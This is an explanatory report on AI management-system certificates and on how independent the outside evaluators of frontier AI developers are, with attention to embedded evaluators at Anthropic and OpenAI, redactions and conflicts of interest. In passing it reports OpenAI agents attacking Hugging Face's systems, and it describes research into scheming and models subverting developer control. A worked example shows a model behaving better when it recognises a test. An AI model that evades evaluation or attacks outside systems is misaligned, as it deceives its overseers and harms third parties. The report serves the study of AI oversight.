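A seller may pay for a certificate to reassure its customers even where no law requires an outside check. The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for developing or using AI.

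To get a certificate, a company decides which of its activities to include, assesses their risks and their possible effects on people, and chooses controls from a list or adds its own. It must document all this, run internal audits and correct the faults it finds. Auditors from a certification firm then read the records and interview staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

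None of this requires the certifier to test a model. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum rate of dangerous answers. If the hospital's supplier has a certificate, the hospital knows that the company has a procedure for finding and fixing bad summaries, but not whether the product gets 4 or 40 summaries in a hundred wrong. The hospital should also check the certificate's scope, because it may cover a different product or only one office.

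Management systems are still worth checking. A working procedure for handling bad findings should have stopped MORSE, the defence contractor, from leaving its false security score uncorrected. Later auditors can also examine an AI company more easily if it records its failed tests. But the EU doesn't treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act, which sets requirements for the AI system as well as the company.

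A certificate's value also depends on who issued it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on the general standard for firms that certify management systems, which bars a firm from certifying a system it recently helped the client design. The newer standard adds that auditors must understand AI, including its risks and how companies develop it, and that the firm must allow enough time for the audit. An accreditation body can check a certifier against these rules.

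Certifiers don't have to be accredited, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark. An accredited certifier still depends on its clients' fees. Accreditation bodies watch some audits in person, which helps, but they don't usually repeat the work independently, the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

AIUC-1 comes closer to checking what a product does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, introduced it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and harms to society. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, makes things up, produces harmful material or misuses its tools. The certificate lasts a year, and the vendor must have the agent retested at least every three months.

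This addresses much of the gap that Staufer and colleagues found in the evidence on AI agents. Testing every few months also suits products that change often, because a vendor could replace the underlying model three or four times between yearly tests.

Passing a test is good evidence that an agent has no common, obvious weakness, but much weaker evidence that it has no rare ones. If an attack succeeds once in every thousand attempts, a round of 500 attempts would miss it about 61% of the time. An agent that handles 10,000 customers a day would still give a determined attacker plenty of chances to succeed.

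The start-up behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for certified agents, which gives it a reason to want accurate tests. But it also earns more if more companies buy certificates and policies, and a young firm may care more about attracting customers now than about claims in five years. A buyer can rely less on the firm's judgement by asking for the test report as well as the certificate, and checking which version of the agent the testers attacked, how many times, and how often they succeeded.

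## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier AI companies?

No American law will require an outside audit of a frontier developer before 2028, when Illinois's requirement takes effect. Until then, evaluators usually need a developer's permission to see more than a customer can. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few evaluators access to internal systems and places to work in their offices. These evaluators can learn far more than most of their predecessors could, but the developers still decide who gets access and can keep much of the evidence out of the published reports.

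### Who does the evaluating

Most of the well-known evaluators are small specialist organisations. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, studies what models can do without human help and whether a developer could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a pandemic, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Commercial firms also do this work, including Accenture, a consultancy, and Goodfire, a start-up that analyses models' internal workings.

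Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, also test frontier models. Taxpayers fund both, so a developer can't threaten their budgets. They can draw on government knowledge of cyberattacks and intelligence that a small non-profit would struggle to obtain. Anthropic says it gives both institutes access for ongoing testing and that their feedback helps it improve its safeguards. But this access is voluntary too, and CAISI could test DeepSeek's model without permission only because anyone can download its weights. A government may also have its own reasons to favour or punish a company, particularly one it buys from.

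The non-profits rely largely on donations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November 2026, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Adan and colleagues would count that as only partial control of METR's resources. METR mostly used this free access to analyse data, so losing it would have slowed METR down without threatening its survival.

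METR had tried a less intrusive arrangement earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can do little to check that statement, but it is far more useful to them than unexplained redactions.

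### Two ways to grade an evaluation

METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1, the 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. It excludes the worst arrangements, such as one in which the developer allows only 100 prompts, chooses them itself and then edits the report. Arrangements that meet the standard can still differ greatly. An evaluator could satisfy AEF-1 whether it spends a month sending prompts to a finished model or a year inside the company.

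Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that address those differences. At level one, evaluators can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At level two, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At level three, they assume even less, and they can rule out material deception only at level four.

The top levels are out of reach. If a developer gives its evaluators records of 10,000 tasks that an AI agent carried out, for example, the evaluators can read every record and still not know whether the developer removed ten others first. To rule that out, they would need a log that the developer can't alter, and similar safeguards for everything else they relied on.

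Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for frontier AI in general and want the leading developers to reach level two soon. They also want findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true, for example because the developer has changed the model. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them. But the scale puts the best of those organisations' past work at its lowest level.

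### From pledges to desks

During the summer, the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research (2026) argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outsiders could not have caught this by testing the finished model, as they usually do, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They would have had to work inside the company while it was training and testing its models.

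In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September.

On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff would look for weaknesses in Anthropic's newest models by attacking them, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay for the work directly, but it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, and that neither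 source of funding existed yet.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories welcomed the pledges and asked for at least five things:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control. They shouldn't be owned by a frontier developer, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on their findings.
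- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms. Redactions should be quick and should protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
- Developers shouldn't be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives such findings.
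- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Accenture's contract seems to fail the first of these, because Accenture also sells services based on Anthropic's models.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The two-page accord has four layers. A developer should first set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team should then check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

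Banks have long used similar layers for their own models, but government examiners can inspect and punish banks. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The accord also defines the third layer loosely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One signatory could hire a firm for two weeks to answer a narrow question, another could give assessors access to its offices for a year, and both could say they had complied. Desai is right about these omissions, although she runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter definitions.

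On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR the promised access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided six METR staff with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Its solution is to show evaluators that information and have them publish reasoned conclusions. The company named SecureBio and Accenture as its other evaluators and said it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

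OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice if they tried. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' internals during training.

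Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, and Google and Meta had also taken part in METR's spring exercise. The open letter cites public statements by Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in favour of embedded evaluators. None of this shows what an evaluator inside these three companies would be allowed to see. The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to judge because several of the evaluators have described them.

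### How close is this to an employee's access?

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see | Time | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at four developers, spring 2026 | Their most capable internal models, including written reasoning, and some non-public information | One month | Companies approve any non-public evidence |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Extensive internal data; about 15 interviews with staff | 11 weeks | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
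| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Six weeks | The same, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

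Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees learn a lot from Slack, where someone might mention a failed test that never reached a formal report.

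OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. One of its managers, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Both sides can be right, because unreleased models and raw training records are more than most outsiders have ever seen, but an ordinary employee still sees much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached much the same conclusion. He welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but noted that the company linked it to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

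METR's access at Anthropic was deeper, but the work was still small. About two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, studying only how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This work has some features of assurance level two, since METR saw a lot of non-public information and could check some of Anthropic's statements against it. A level-two assessment would also have to cover the company's other risks, such as the security of its model weights.

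### What the developers still control

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But unlike an AI developer, a bank has to let its supervisors in and can't send them away for finding something. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. Anthropic made its pledge publicly, so throwing METR out would be embarrassing, but a developer has quieter options, such as letting a pilot end without arranging another.

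Transluce's timetable shows how this could create pressure. Its six weeks begin in early December, and it and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and better access, though the details aren't final. So Transluce may be finishing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI for the access it wants. It has no contract fee at stake, but an evaluator can want data as much as an accounting firm wants fees.

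OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out someone it expected to be difficult. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing how many people a developer rejected and the reasons it gave.

The developer also has a lot of influence over scope. METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one selected training run. If the worst behaviour occurred in another run, METR could do excellent work and still miss it. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This is a good rule because refusing then has a downside for the developer. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives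 and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take its concerns directly to the committee.

Apollo's evaluators can talk freely to the staff OpenAI has approved, but if anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Still, an engineer whom OpenAI hasn't approved and who believes a manager left an awkward result out of a safety report can't tell the evaluators without the company finding out. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA feared the consequences of reporting pressure from their managers, even though they had a formal duty to the regulator.

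Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI declines to confirm them, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and employees' mistakes, but it could also reduce an accurate tip to a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

These terms give the evaluators a good deal of technical independence, since they choose many of their own methods and can run their own analyses. Their managerial independence is weaker because the developer sets the boundaries of the work. In IEEE's integrated form of IV&V, checkers also work beside the developers but answer to someone else, which avoids this weakness.

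### Fees, partnerships and takeover offers

Anthropic's evaluators differ most on money. METR took none, whereas Accenture has a potentially large contract. If Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture in fees, Accenture would receive about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. Even a client that a firm could afford to lose can compromise its independence, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen.

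Accenture's partnerships with AI developers may be a larger conflict than the fees. Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude to help businesses adopt it. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe for some common use, they would be reporting a problem with a product that their colleagues were recommending to clients. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. The second partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture a stake in the sales of two competing developers.

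Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially. A company as big as Accenture can pass that test more easily than the open letter's, which rules out other significant business with the developer. The open letter's test is better for this case because the managers whose careers depend on the partnership are the most exposed to the conflict, even though Anthropic is a small part of Accenture's business.

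Hiring Accenture still has an advantage, because it can supply many more people than METR, and a developer with dozens of systems needs more testing than a few small non-profits could do. Anthropic was also open about the problem. Its proposed remedy, a pooled or government fund, would remove the direct financial link between developer and evaluator but wouldn't affect Accenture's consulting business.

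Goodfire's role at OpenAI is harder to call independent. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but OpenAI may make another offer, and Goodfire's founders and investors will know that. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider should treat it as expert help for the developer.

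### Friends, flatmates and shared beliefs

An evaluator can refuse money and still find it hard to criticise people it knows well. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated someone at the client, would have to withdraw from an audit. He concludes that METR isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic.

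*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI a possible threat to human survival. This belief could bias an evaluation in either direction. Someone who expects a catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, but may also be lenient with a developer that seems to share the same fear.

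The field is small, so some ties between evaluators and developers are hard to avoid. The people who best understand how frontier models go wrong have often worked at a developer, studied with someone who works at one, or gone to the same few conferences. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who were independent but easy to fool. It is more practical for an evaluator to keep individuals away from companies where they recently worked or where a partner or close friend works. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors.

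METR's published work is some evidence that it doesn't simply endorse the conclusions of the companies it evaluates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

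METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August report, which was less definite than the public one. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but readers without the private version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

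This was a real correction and must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, but it was mild, since METR agreed with the most important conclusion. A friendly evaluator might publish this kind of criticism but nothing harsher. It would be stronger evidence of METR's independence if it publicly said that a close partner's model was too dangerous to use.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. METR said in its main study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that it had been able to share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

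That reason is plausible, because METR was studying how Anthropic uses AI to build better AI, and a detailed account would be valuable to any rival. But the same right to redact would let a developer remove embarrassing evidence, and readers can't tell which reason is behind a redaction. As partial protection, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

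METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed with the main estimate. Other experts, who might interpret the redacted evidence differently, can't see it.

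So when readers accept the headline figure, they are mostly trusting METR's judgement. That is better than trusting Anthropic's, but METR's independence then matters far more than it would if the evidence were public. A second evaluator with the same access and no contact with METR would help a great deal, particularly if both had to write down their conclusions before comparing them. The open letter's request for several evaluators who can publish their disagreements is similar. OpenAI's four evaluators each have their own topic, so there may be little overlap to compare.

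Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. If it found that the internal model deceived its testers more often than the public one, it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete report, but the public would learn only about the released models. The limit applies to the models that embedded evaluators are best placed to study, since anyone can test a released model to some extent.

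Readers can at least compare two versions of the evaluator's review in an earlier disagreement. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the updated review described. Readers can therefore check whether METR softened its criticism after talking to Anthropic, or Anthropic changed its report after reading the criticism.

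### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A published finding is of limited use if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, is the largest attempt to check whether developers ignore such findings. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that governments, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. Most weren't bad news about an identifiable model or developer, but 211 described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

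Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the team looked for a specific public response that the company explicitly linked to the finding, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access. It found no such response for 154 of them (86%). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

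Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings, since a developer might fix a weakness and say nothing, or announce a fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings. Anthropic's description of how the two government institutes help it improve its safeguards suggests that some of this happens, and a company has good reasons not to explain every repair to potential attackers. Casper also signed the open letter on embedded evaluators, so he had already taken a side on whether outside evaluation needs strengthening.

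Still, a fix is of little use to people outside the company if they can't see it. The hospital can't tell whether a weakness that an evaluator reported in March is still there in September, and the evaluator can't either unless it repeats the test. When an FAA engineer or a bank's validator finds a serious fault, the work stops until someone responds, but frontier evaluators usually can't even require a reply.

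Casper and colleagues compared evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. The White House accord partly follows this approach by calling for board committees to make sure that problems are fixed. But a board committee answers to the company, and the accord doesn't oblige it to tell the public what it did. A developer could go further on its own by publishing a list of significant findings from its embedded evaluators, with a date and status for each, and letting the evaluator confirm when the problem was fixed.

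### Independent and wrong

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access, resources or influence over decisions. Even with all three, they could give false reassurance, because the test may not measure what they think it does. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

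Evaluation awareness can mislead even independent evaluators, because a model that recognises it is in a test may behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks that it takes to be real and never in tasks that it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, an evaluator who runs 300 of them should see about three cases of misbehaviour, or 1%. Customers who gave it 300 real tasks would see about 30. A second evaluator with a similar test would also find about 1%, which would seem to confirm the first result. Both figures would be about a tenth of the rate in real tasks, even though neither evaluator had taken money from the developer or softened its findings.

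Embedded evaluators can partly get around the problem of models recognizing tests. They may be able to study records of a model's real use inside the company, where it had less reason to suspect a test. They can also read its written reasoning for signs that it noticed it was being tested. This is a strong argument for deep access, apart from any concern about honesty.

METR's study of Anthropic has a different measurement problem. It relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number. On that measure, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too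 low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

An evaluator with no ties to anyone would face the same choice between 1.4 and 1.9. METR handled this well by publishing both figures and explaining the gap, but its independence could not help it determine which was right. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that doubts about the state of the science are as common as doubts about evaluators' independence.

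The two problems can make each other worse. When careful people could defend any number from 1.1 to 2.9, an evaluator who wants to please the developer can pick one near the bottom without writing anything false. A biased evaluator risks more embarrassment when a test has a clear right answer, such as whether a password check works.
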